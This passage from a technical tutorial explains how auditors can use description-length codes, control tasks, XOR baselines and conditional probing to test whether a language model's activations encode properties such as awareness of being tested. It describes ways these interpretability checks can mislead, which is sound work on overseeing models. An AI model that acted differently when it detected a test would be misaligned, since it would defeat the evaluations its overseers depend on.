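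The formula for L assumes that the receiver already has the trained probe. If not, the sender has to transmit it too, and writing out its parameters directly takes too many bits. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 parameters, which take 131,104 bits at 32 bits each, while 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits with no probe. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, give a similar figure for image classifiers, where writing out a million weights takes about 200 times as many bits as the uniform code for the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. The online code and the variational code account for the probe in fewer bits.

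### The online code

In the online code, the sender never transmits the weights. The receiver trains an identical probe on the labels that have already arrived:

1. Fix the probe family, the training procedure, the random seed, the order of the examples and the boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n between blocks.
2. Send the first block with the uniform code.
3. Train a new probe on all the labels sent so far.
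4. Use it to predict the next block, and record its total loss in base 2 before training on that block.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every label has been sent, and add up the costs.

With qᵢ for the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ qᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and j runs over the block from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Each prediction depends only on labels that the receiver has, so multiplying the predictions gives a proper probability for the whole sequence, and the argument above applies. Any early stopping or recalibration must also use only labels already sent, or the code is no longer one the receiver could decode.

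In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 labels, half of them positive, divided into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The auditor runs the same probe on the real labels and on a control task.

| Block | Real, bits per label | Real, total | Control, bits per label | Control, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.0 | 200 |
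| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.7 | 420 |
| All | | 280 | | 830 |

The uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so the real labels compress by a factor of 3.6 and the control labels by 1.2. In the second block, the control labels take more bits than guessing would, because a probe trained on 100 random labels makes confident mistakes. By the last block, many of the groups have already appeared in training, so the probe can reproduce their labels. If each group stayed within one block, the control labels could not compress except by chance, for the same reason that a control probe scores 50% on unseen templates.

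Voita and Titov (2020), who introduced these codes to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also estimate how many bits are needed to describe the probe itself. They subtract the loss of a probe trained on all the data from the length of the online code. With online codes of 280 bits for the real labels and 830 bits for the control labels, final losses of 80 and 20 bits would leave 200 and 810 bits for the probes. Almost all of the code for the control task would then be spent on memorising labels.

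### The variational code

The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, but only to the precision the probe needs. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on a prior distribution α over the probe's m weights, and the sender rounds each weight to a grid with spacing ε. Sending the weights θ then takes about −log₂( α(θ)εᵐ ) bits.

Usually many nearby settings of the weights fit the labels about equally well. The sender can describe them with a distribution β and pick one at random, taking the random bits from some other message that also has to go out. Once the receiver has the labels, they can repeat the training, work out β and read those bits back. This refunds −log₂( β(θ)εᵐ ) bits. The spacing cancels, and the average net cost of the weights is

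KL(β ‖ α) = E[ log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) ].

Adding the cost of the labels gives

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[ −Σ log₂ q_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) ],

where both averages are over weights drawn from β. For one weight with a standard normal prior and a normal β with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the first term is

log₂(1/σ) + (μ² + σ² − 1) / (2 ln 2).

A weight of 1 takes 3.3 bits to encode at a precision of 0.1 and 6.6 bits at a precision of 0.01. A weight that stays at its prior takes no bits, so a large probe can have a short code if most of its weights are unused.

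To compute the code, the auditor

1. chooses the probe family and the prior before looking at the labels;
2. replaces each weight with a mean and a standard deviation;
3. trains both to minimise L_var on all n labels, drawing new weights at each step;
4. reports the final L_var, with the cost of the weights and the cost of the labels listed separately.

The code length of the weights counts once for the whole dataset, so if the training code averages the label loss over the n examples, it must also divide the weight term by n.

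For most audits, the online code is the better choice. It uses an ordinary probe and needs no prior, and its blocks show how many labels the probe needed to learn the pattern. The variational code is more useful when the auditor wants to see how large a probe the labels require, but it is harder to train and can give much longer codes than necessary. Blier and Ollivier needed 22,200 bits for the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with their best variational code and 4,100 with an online code. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 89,000 and 45,300. Voita and Titov found that the two codes had nearly the same length in their experiments, and tentatively attributed this to a different variational method.

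### Real and random labels on ELMo

Voita and Titov took the part-of-speech task, the control task and the ELMo model from Hewitt and Liang. They trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 950,028 words. Their variational method removes units that the probe doesn't need. The last column lists how many of the 1,024 inputs and how many units in each hidden layer remained. Code lengths are in kilobits.

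| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 | 406, 33, 49 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 | 664, 55, 35 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 | 750, 75, 41 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 | 815, 308, 481 |

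Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every context. This suits the random control labels, which depend only on the word, but many English words change their part of speech between sentences. The probe was therefore more accurate on the control labels than on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. The code was still 104 kilobits shorter for the real labels, because the probe could predict them with a much simpler rule.

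The pruned probes support the same conclusion. On layer 1, the probe for real labels kept about 40,000 weights and the probe for random labels kept about 307,000. Both counts include the connections to the 45 output tags.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight of the ten settings, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. On layers 1 and 2, the real labels had higher accuracy and shorter code in every setting, so accuracy failed only on layer 0, which is unusual. Code length also gave steadier comparisons between layers. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed, but their code lengths stayed well apart.

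The claim that description length needs no search for probe settings holds for the code length of the real labels and for which task has the shorter code, but not for the size of the gap between the tasks. On layer 0, the online code for real labels stayed between 163 and 173 kilobits across the ten settings, while the code for control labels rose from 275 kilobits with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to 438 with one of 50. An auditor who publishes the difference or ratio between the two codes therefore has to state which probe was used, as with selectivity.

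### Comparing trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with an untrained version. Like Hewitt and Liang's, it kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above layer 0. They used a different probe and, for most of these tasks, a larger collection of texts. The table gives accuracy and online code length in kilobits for layer 1, with layer 0 for comparison.

| Task | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
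|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Semantic role | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

On parts of speech, the trained network was only 2.1 points more accurate than the untrained one, but its code was a third shorter. In the same row, context saved 270 kilobits relative to layer 0, but 168 of those came from the untrained network's random mixing of neighbouring words. An auditor who reported only the 270 would credit training with savings that came from the architecture.

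The results are less consistent for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probe on the untrained layer 1 had higher accuracy than the one on layer 0 but a longer online code. On layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), but the online code was longer for the untrained network (65 kilobits) than for the trained one (55). When the difference between two models is this small, the auditor should compute both codes before claiming that one model encodes the property better.

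The size of the pruned probe was also less useful for telling trained networks from untrained ones than for telling real labels from random ones. For parts of speech on layer 1, pruning left hidden layers of 42 and 172 units for the trained network and 50 and 228 for the untrained one.

### Deciding whether a nonlinear probe has earned its capacity

A Pareto curve shows the trade-off between complexity and accuracy without saying how much complexity a gain is worth. Description length sets an exchange rate, since both are in bits. An auditor can use it to decide between a linear and a nonlinear encoding:

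1. Compute the online code for every probe family, with the same examples, order and blocks.
2. Take the shortest code from a nonlinear family and add log₂ M, where M is the number of families tried. This pays for telling the receiver which family to use.
3. Accept a nonlinear encoding only if the total is shorter than the best linear code.

The linear code omits the extra log₂ M bits because linear probes are the default that both sides assume. Adding those bits to every family's code length would not change how the families compare.

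Here is an invented example with the same blocks as before. Every family pays 100 bits for the first block.

| Probe family | Bits per label, 101–200 | 201–400 | 401–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full activation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 780 |
| Linear, 12 principal components | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 800 |
| Quadratic, 12 principal components | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 520 |
| Hidden layer, 16 units | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 580 |
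| Hidden layer, 1,024 units | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 660 |

With five families, specifying which one was used adds log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The quadratic probe's total is 522.3 bits, compared with 780, so the auditor accepts a nonlinear encoding and reports the quadratic form. The three nonlinear probes predict the last block equally well, so a single held-out score could not have distinguished them.

The comparison includes a linear probe on 12 components because a linear probe on thousands of coordinates may overfit and so have a long code. A quadratic probe on 12 components could then have a shorter code only because its input is smaller. The auditor should also tune the penalty on large weights at least as carefully for the linear probe as for the others.

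The size of the saving has a meaning in terms of chance. Let r(y) be the probability that the linear code gives to a sequence of labels, and q(y) the probability behind the nonlinear code with its surcharge. If the labels really followed r, the average of q(y)/r(y) would be

Σ r(y) · q(y)/r(y) = Σ q(y) ≤ 1.

A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of reaching 2ᵏ. So if the linear predictions were correct, the nonlinear total would have a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of being k or more bits shorter than the linear total. For ten bits, that probability is less than one in a thousand. The added log₂ M bits correct for having tried several families, provided M counts everything the auditor searched over. For example, five families on 80 layers with four penalties make 1,600 combinations, which add 10.6 bits.

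This calculation overstates the saving when examples repeat. If ten paraphrases of one template share a label, a probe that gets the template right has its saving counted ten times. The auditor should then send one transcript per template, or keep all ten in one block and divide their combined code length by ten. Keeping each template in one block also prevents a wide probe from shortening the code by recognising templates. Where that is impossible, the same comparison on the control task shows how much of the saving memorising could explain.

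A shorter code doesn't show which property made it shorter, either. Donnelly and colleagues' BBH prompts would have produced a very short code because their first word revealed the label.

### Why a real nonlinear encoding can fail the test

A nonlinear probe pays most of its extra cost early and recovers it gradually. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected cost of sending N labels with a given predictor as a fixed cost C for the predictor plus a loss ℓ for each label:

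total = C + Nℓ.

The more complex predictor wins only when

N > (C_nonlinear − C_linear) / (ℓ_linear − ℓ_nonlinear).

In the example above, suppose that only the probe with 1,024 hidden units could read the property. After 400 labels, its code would be 420 bits long and the linear code 360, so the auditor would reject the nonlinear encoding. Each further label narrows the gap by 0.3 bits, so the two codes would be the same length after 600 labels, or about 608 with the surcharge included. The quadratic probe has the right shape for the feature, and its code would be only 280 bits long after 400 labels, so the auditor would reach the right answer by then. A well-chosen narrow family of probes can therefore save more labels than better training of a wide one.

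*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case that extends XOR to many bits. The label is 1 when an odd number of bits in a secret subset of a d-bit input are 1. One representation is the raw input, and the other is a noisy copy of the label. With far fewer than d examples, the noisy copy gives better predictions and a shorter code. With somewhat more than d, a learner can usually solve for the secret subset exactly, but the raw input may still have the longer code because the earlier labels took many bits to encode. The raw input is much better on both measures only when the examples far outnumber d.

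An auditor can often tell from the last block whether they have too few labels. If the nonlinear probe's total description length is longer than the linear probe's, but it needs fewer bits per label in the last block, the result is undecided. Dividing the difference in total length by the difference in bits per label then estimates how many more labels to collect. If the nonlinear probe still needs more bits per label in the last block, the data give no sign of a nonlinear encoding, though a badly trained probe would produce the same result.

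More labels are not always safer. Marty and colleagues argue that a learner with little data will use a simple shortcut, while one with a great deal of data can learn a complicated cue that works only in the settings it was trained on. Their example uses handwritten digits, with colour as the simple shortcut and a bank of small watermarks as the complicated cue. In an audit, a wide probe trained on a large dataset from a few sources could learn the style of each source, which would give a shorter code but still a wrong finding.

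### Dependence on the amount of data

The crossover affects comparisons between layers as well as between probes. Whitney and colleagues measured the online code for parts of speech on ELMo with two amounts of data. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labels, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1, but the longest with 474,838 labels, at 92,403 nats against 52,649. An auditor who ran only the smaller experiment would have chosen the wrong layer.

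Code lengths also never settle. If the activations don't determine the label completely, each new label costs something, and the total grows for ever. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose the surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a tolerance ε fixed in advance:

SDL = Σᵢ max( 0, Lᵢ − ε ),

where Lᵢ is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels. This is the cost of learning a predictor that is good enough, and once the loss has fallen below ε, more data adds nothing.

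For the 280-bit example with a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the surplus is

100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.1 + 0 = 140 bits.

The control probe's loss never falls to 0.2 bits, so its surplus of 630 bits is only a lower bound, and the auditor would report it as "more than 630". In the ELMo experiment with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, 461 labels gave only lower bounds for all three layers. With the full data, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still hadn't reached the tolerance. Whitney and colleagues also suggest counting the labels needed to reach the tolerance, which was about 238,000 for layer 1 and twice as many for layer 2.

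Auditors should also choose the tolerance before seeing the results. Whitney and colleagues recommend setting it to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw input, a target known to be achievable because that model has already reached it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove the need for a tolerance by subtracting the final model's total test loss on n examples from the description length. If the final probe in the 280-bit example had a test loss of 0.1 bits per label, its excess would be 180 bits. A probe that learns nothing has an excess near zero, so in an audit the excess means little without the final loss. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for a different purpose, to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. They expect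 the excess to be small relative to the improvement in the first case and large in the second.

Their analysis also gives the auditor a way to test the software. When each example's label is random, the expected excess is zero, however long training lasts. An auditor can give every transcript its own random label and run the online code. If the total is well below that of the uniform code, labels are leaking between blocks.

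### Order, optimiser and prior

The length of a single online code depends on the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order in every comparison, or averaging over several, and reporting the variation. For an audit with 1,000 labels, ten or more shuffles of the blocks take little compute, and the auditor should record how much the difference in code length between two families varies across shuffles.

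The optimiser matters because a measured code length is only an upper limit on the shortest code the probe family could achieve. A poorly trained or overconfident probe produces a code that is too long. A single wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits, which cancels a saving of 0.3 bits on each of 33 labels. A short nonlinear code is therefore evidence for the encoding even if training was imperfect, as long as the linear probe was trained well, but a long one may only reflect poor training.

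In the variational code, the prior determines which probes take few bits to describe. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls the choice of prior "seemingly arbitrary" and proves that Transformer encoders have an asymptotically optimal family of variational codes. That guarantee helps little with a few hundred labels, because a constant number of extra bits can decide the comparison. An auditor who uses this code should repeat the measurement with a narrower and a wider prior, and shouldn't rely on a result that changes with them.

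### Bayesian evidence

Instead of training one probe, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, average over all the weights that the prior allows. The evidence for a probe family is the probability that it gives to the labels before any training:

p(y | h) = ∫ α(θ) Πᵢ q_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) dθ.

A probe family gives the observed labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them, or if it is so flexible that it spreads its probability over too many labellings. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is also a code length. The variational code is never shorter than this, and has the same length only when β is the exact Bayesian posterior. Splitting the evidence into one factor per label gives an online code with single-label blocks, whose total length doesn't depend on the order of the labels.

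Immer and colleagues compared linear probes with probes of one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks, and chose the probe with the highest evidence for each representation. On tasks about single words and pairs of words, the best probe for real representations usually had a hidden layer. Selectivity, by contrast, tends to favour linear probes. On two sentence tasks, a linear probe was always best, but its evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, so it was probably just predicting the most common answer. They also found that a linear probe on BERT overfitted unless they penalised large weights.

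They never found more evidence for random representations than for pretrained ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they used a new noise vector for each example, which carried no information about the text. Representations from an untrained network do carry such information and would have been a much harder test.

The exact evidence is intractable for a probe with a hidden layer, so the method approximates it. Immer and colleagues also choose the weight penalty, which acts as the prior, by maximising the evidence on the same labels. The description length leaves out the bits needed to encode that choice. This omission is small for one penalty, but it might not be in an extension with a separate penalty for every weight, where an auditor should check the ranking against an online code.

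### Uses on language models in 2025 and 2026

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) combines description length with a nonlinear probe, an approach that an audit could copy. Language models played repeated games, and probes were trained to predict the opponent's type from the models' activations. The linear probe did worse when the type took more steps of reasoning to infer. It might have missed harder inferences that the models stored nonlinearly, but a probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way, with the largest drop again between one step and two. The study then computed an online code for each layer, which addresses the opposite concern, that a probe tuned on a fixed training set succeeded because of its own capacity.

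*PolyPythias* (2025) extends the evidence on stability from the probe's random seed, which Voita and Titov varied, to the language model's. It used probes trained with a description-length loss to compare fifty pretraining runs, and what the probes extracted remained similar across seeds. This gives an auditor with only one copy of a model some reassurance that a finding about ordinary linguistic properties isn't an accident of one training run. It is less clear whether the same would be true of a rarer property such as test awareness.

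Other studies use the method mainly as a replacement for accuracy. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because ordinary probe scores depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), on models of word inflection, divides the uniform code by the online code to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. The ratio removes the effect of having more labels to send, but not the learning effect that Whitney and colleagues found. The probe still encodes early labels inefficiently, and these make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

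*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, sets a stricter standard for control tasks. Under this standard, a selective probe should compress the real labels but need at least about as many bits as the uniform code for the control labels. The probe in the 1,000-label example would fail because it sent the control labels in 830 bits, fewer than the uniform code needs. An auditor who adopts this standard should first check whether groups recur across blocks. If they do, some compression of the control labels shows only that the activations identify the group, and the auditor should recompute both codes with each group confined to one block.

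## Checking that the probe does not work out the concept for itself

A probe can pass the checks described so far even if it computes the concept itself and the model does not. A control task tests whether the probe can memorise labels, and the online code penalises it for needing many labels to learn. Neither detects a probe that reads two facts from the activations and combines them by a simple rule. Such a probe memorises nothing, learns the rule from few labels and applies it correctly to new inputs.

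### Two linear features and a product

Suppose an auditor's test prompts are either exam questions without a list of tools or agent tasks with one. The ordinary prompts are either exam questions that users pasted into an assistant with a list of tools or plain conversations without one. Let A mean that the prompt is an exam question and B that it lists tools. In this dataset, a prompt is a test when exactly one of A and B is true, which is A XOR B. Suppose also that the model has a linear feature for A and another for B, but never combines them and does not represent being tested.

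Write a = 1 if A is true and −1 if not, and b in the same way for B. The activation has the coordinates

x₁ = a + noise and x₂ = b + noise,

where the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Prompt | a | b | −ab | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question, no tools | 1 | −1 | 1 | test |
| Agent task, tools | −1 | 1 | 1 | test |
| Exam question, tools | 1 | 1 | −1 | ordinary |
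| Conversation, no tools | −1 | −1 | −1 | ordinary |

A linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. A quadratic probe can use the score −x₁x₂, which is wrong only when the noise flips the sign of one coordinate and not the other. The noise flips a given coordinate with a probability of 0.023, so the error rate is

2 × 0.023 × 0.977 ≈ 0.045.

The probe is therefore about 95.5% accurate, on new templates as well as old ones.

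If 160 training templates, 40 at each corner of the square, are given random labels, the probe can at best learn the more common label at each corner, because it cannot distinguish templates at the same corner. By chance, that label covers about 55% of the templates there, so selectivity is about 40 points out of a possible 50.

The code is short too. A probe that always gives its answer a probability of 0.955 pays about 0.26 bits per label. If it has learned the rule after 100 labels, sending 1,000 takes

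100 + 900 × 0.26 = 334 bits,

against about 1,000 for the best linear code. By the test in the previous section, the auditor would accept a nonlinear encoding with more than 600 bits to spare. That is correct in the narrow sense that one can recover the label from the activations, though not with a weighted sum. The mistake would be to conclude that the model represents being tested.

### Comparing the target with arbitrary combinations

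Random labels miss this error because they break the link between the label and A and B, which is what the probe relies on. A matching control needs labels that the probe could assemble but the model has no reason to compute:

1. Collect features that linear probes read well from the same layer, such as the prompt's language, its topic or whether it contains a number. They should be roughly balanced and independent of one another.
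2. For every pair of features, label the prompts with the XOR of the two.
3. Train the same kind of probe on each set of labels, with the same prompts and the same split.
4. See where the target's score falls among the others.

A linear score can compute all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs except XOR and its complement, so the auditor needs to test a quadratic probe only on the XOR of each pair of features. Twenty features give 190 pairs. If the probe reads most of these XORs as well as it reads test awareness, its score is no evidence that the model computed test awareness. A probe with a hidden layer can also combine three features. There are 1,140 such triples, so the auditor can test a sample of them.

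A target that stands out may still be a combination of two features that are unusually easy to read. The auditor can check a suspected pair by calculating how well the probe should do by assembling it. If linear probes read A with accuracy p and B with accuracy q, and their errors are independent, the XOR of their answers has an accuracy of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With 95% and 90%, this is 86%, so that pair could not easily explain a score of 96% on the target. The solver of the BlueDot puzzle more simply checked whether any combination of two other labels matched "country". Both methods cover only the features on the auditor's list.

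### Language models and arbitrary XORs

A model may have a separate direction for A XOR B, which a linear probe could read, even when it has no use for the combination. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to disprove this and ended up supporting it. One might also expect such a direction if the model had computed A XOR B for its own use, so finding one does not show that it did.

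Marks used true and false statements about where cities are, with and without the word "not", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The probes read layer 14 of Llama 2 13B at the final full stop. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not".

Marks then shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters, which destroys what the model learned but preserves many of the weights' statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did no better than 75% on the XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% by computing OR, which agrees with XOR in three cases out of four. The extra direction therefore seems to come from training.

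It isn't clear how general this is. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one commenter used a different model and replaced negation with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes classified each feature with over 90% accuracy but never got above 75% on the XOR. Another commenter found that in Pythia-70M, a small open model, probe accuracy on the XOR passed 75% only in the last layer and at one training checkpoint.

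One explanation offered there is interference. If the same attention heads carry both features, the model may write A slightly differently when B is present. A probe can exploit even a small difference if it is systematic. In Marks's experiment, the two simple features lay along the first and third principal components, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward. Low variance along a probe's direction is therefore a reason for suspicion, though a safety-relevant property could also have low variance.

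An auditor should therefore also run the 190 combinations through the linear probe. If that probe can decode all of them, the auditor should treat a linear score on a compound concept as cautiously as a quadratic one.

These XOR directions can also make a good probe fail on new data. Suppose every training prompt has b = −1. The XOR term −ab then equals a, so the two directions are indistinguishable in the training data. If both vary equally, the probe gives them equal weight and its score is a − ab. On prompts with b = 1, the terms cancel and the score is zero. Marks notes that real probes usually transfer better than this, which is consistent with the XOR directions being weaker.

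### Baselines for the text, the architecture and the training

| Baseline | What it tests | If it matches the real probe |
|---|---|---|
| Equally expressive classifier on the text | Whether the wording gives away the label | The result is little evidence about the model |
| The model's embedding layer | Whether the separate words are enough | The label needs no processing of context |
| Randomly initialised model | Whether untrained mixing of tokens is enough | This probe detects no effect of training |
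| Earlier checkpoint | Whether a later stage of training added the property | The later stage is probably not the source |

The text classifier must be as expressive as the probe. A linear classifier on word counts cannot compute the XOR of two words, so it would score near 50% in the example with exam questions and tools. The quadratic probe would then seem to have found something hidden in the activations, although the wording determines every label. To avoid this, the auditor can give the text classifier product terms or a hidden layer, or fine-tune a small language model on the text.

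*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) builds such a comparison into a test for contamination, meaning that benchmark questions were in a model's training data. Any difference in topic or style between the suspect questions and the clean ones would help a probe separate them, so the paper requires a two-part control, consisting of a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. The classifier's inputs are the average embedding vector, short character sequences, counts such as length and punctuation, and the likelihood of the text under an independent language model. The probe must also use activations from before the answer, because later ones could reveal whether the model gets the question right.

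Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's can give very misleading results. In Braun's simulations without contamination, the false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it depended on how many inputs the text classifier had.

| Inputs to the surface classifier | Its accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

Adding inputs made the classifier harder to fit, so it performed worse and the probe's advantage seemed larger. An auditor can weaken a text baseline in the same way by adding thousands of word features without adding data.

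Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. The accuracies at the different layers get weights w that sum to zero, so subtracting the same baseline from every layer has no effect:

Σ w_ℓ (acc_ℓ − baseline) = Σ w_ℓ acc_ℓ.

Surface differences can become easier or harder to read with depth, so Braun also subtracts the depth profile of a probe that separates two groups of clean questions. In four audits of models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, this correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. Including that variation raised the only promising p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The two-part control is worth copying, but the full procedure has not yet detected contamination in any model known to have it, including these four.

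The embedding layer comes before any attention, so its vectors contain no context. If the probe normally reads the last token, the auditor should not use that token's embedding alone. The last token may be the same full stop in every prompt, and the baseline would then score at chance simply because its input never varies. The average embedding over the whole prompt makes a fairer comparison.

A probe can outperform its control even on an untrained network. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a probe could detect from a model's activations that the model had memorised a passage, such as the opening of a software licence. They trained a linear probe to separate memorised passages from paraphrases and tested it on a passage left out of its training data. They then subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained to separate two sets of paraphrases. With seven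 passages, the mean gap across the layers of Pythia-70M was +0.323. The gap was still +0.188 in a randomly initialised copy, which had memorised nothing.

More than half of the average effect therefore appeared without training. The untrained network's gap must come from the wording or from chance, which is possible because there were only seven passages. Perhaps well-known texts share stylistic features that their paraphrases lose. The two networks differ more clearly in individual layers than in their averages, so an auditor should compare them layer by layer. In the untrained network, the gap peaked at +0.327 in the first layer and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained network, it peaked at +0.643 in the fourth layer.

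Testing a probe on a random network can reveal that the probe builds the concept itself from surface features, because those features survive in the random network and the probe succeeds there too. This check fails when the model learned one of the parts in training. In Marks's shuffled model, for example, probes could no longer read whether a statement was true. A quadratic probe that combined truth with negation would therefore succeed on the trained model and fail on the shuffled one. The comparison would then wrongly suggest that the model had learned the combination, when it had learned only one of the parts.

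Comparing checkpoints has the same weakness, but it can show which stage of training changed the model. An auditor who suspects that reinforcement learning made a model able to recognise when it is being tested can train one probe on the checkpoint from before that stage and another on the checkpoint from after it. If the auditor reused the first probe and it failed on the later checkpoint, they could not tell whether the model had lost the property or now represented it along a different direction.

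### Control functions and gain

These comparisons subtract one score from another. Pimentel and colleagues give the subtraction a meaning in bits in their 2020 work on mutual information. A *control function* c takes an activation and returns something less informative, such as the word it belongs to or that word's fastText vector. The *gain* is the information that is lost:

G = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h)) = H(Y | c(h)) − H(Y | h).

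Since c(h) depends only on h, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y; h) = I(Y; c(h)) + I(Y; h | c(h)).

The gain is therefore the information that the activation carries about the label once c(h) is known, and it cannot be negative.

Estimates of the gain can be negative, even though the true gain cannot. To estimate it, the auditor trains one probe on the control c(h) and another on the representation h, then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's. Each loss is too high by that probe's error, so the estimate is off by the difference between the two errors. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain of BERT over two word-level controls, fastText and one-hot vectors. The table gives their results for parts of speech, in bits.

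| Language | Label entropy | Loss, BERT | Loss, fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

On part-of-speech labels, BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and by less than 9% of the label entropy. On dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word, it beat fastText in all 11, but by at most 12%. The part-of-speech results, like the Pareto curves, suggest that part-of-speech labelling is a poor test of what a model does with context.

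The last column shows how a weak control can mislead. A one-hot vector identifies the word, so it contains at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. But a probe has to learn each one-hot word separately, so with limited data it does much worse than with fastText vectors. In Turkish, BERT does worse than the fastText control but much better than the one-hot control. An auditor should report the gain over the strongest control available.

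For an audit, the control function c could return the prompt's word counts. With perfect probes, the gain would then measure only how much information word order adds to those counts, which is a fact about language.

### Conditioning on what is already known

Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2021, brings the same idea to usable information. Let b be the baseline vector and V the probe family. The quantity is

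I_V(h → Y | b) = H_V(Y | b) − H_V(Y | b, h).

The auditor trains one probe on b joined to a vector of zeros and a second probe of the same form on b joined to h, then subtracts the second probe's held-out loss from the first's.

Measuring what the activation h adds to the baseline b can give a very different result from comparing b and h separately. Suppose a label has four equally common values, so two bits identify it. The baseline contains only the first bit, and the activation contains only the second. Each input alone gives 1 bit, so the difference between them is zero. Together they give 2 bits, so the activation adds 1 bit to the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when they conditioned on context-free word vectors, properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought.

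In conditional probing, too, the probe can work out the concept for itself. If the baseline b contains A and the representation h contains B, a probe with a hidden layer can compute A XOR B from them. The measured conditional information is then 1 bit, even though neither input contained A XOR B.

The auditor can avoid this by setting b to the scores of the linear probes for all the known features and applying the quadratic probe to b. In the example with exam questions and tools, b consists of x₁ and x₂, which already give the lowest possible loss, so the rest of the activation adds nothing. A value clearly above zero would mean that the activations contain information about tests that pairs of these features do not provide. With twenty features, the quadratic probe on b has 231 parameters and covers all 190 pairs at once, so this method complements the separate comparisons described above.

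Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, so it makes no difference whether one randomises the labels or the representations. The idea is easiest to see when randomising removes every link between them. On the real data, the probe's loss is

H(Y) − I(Y; h) + D₁,

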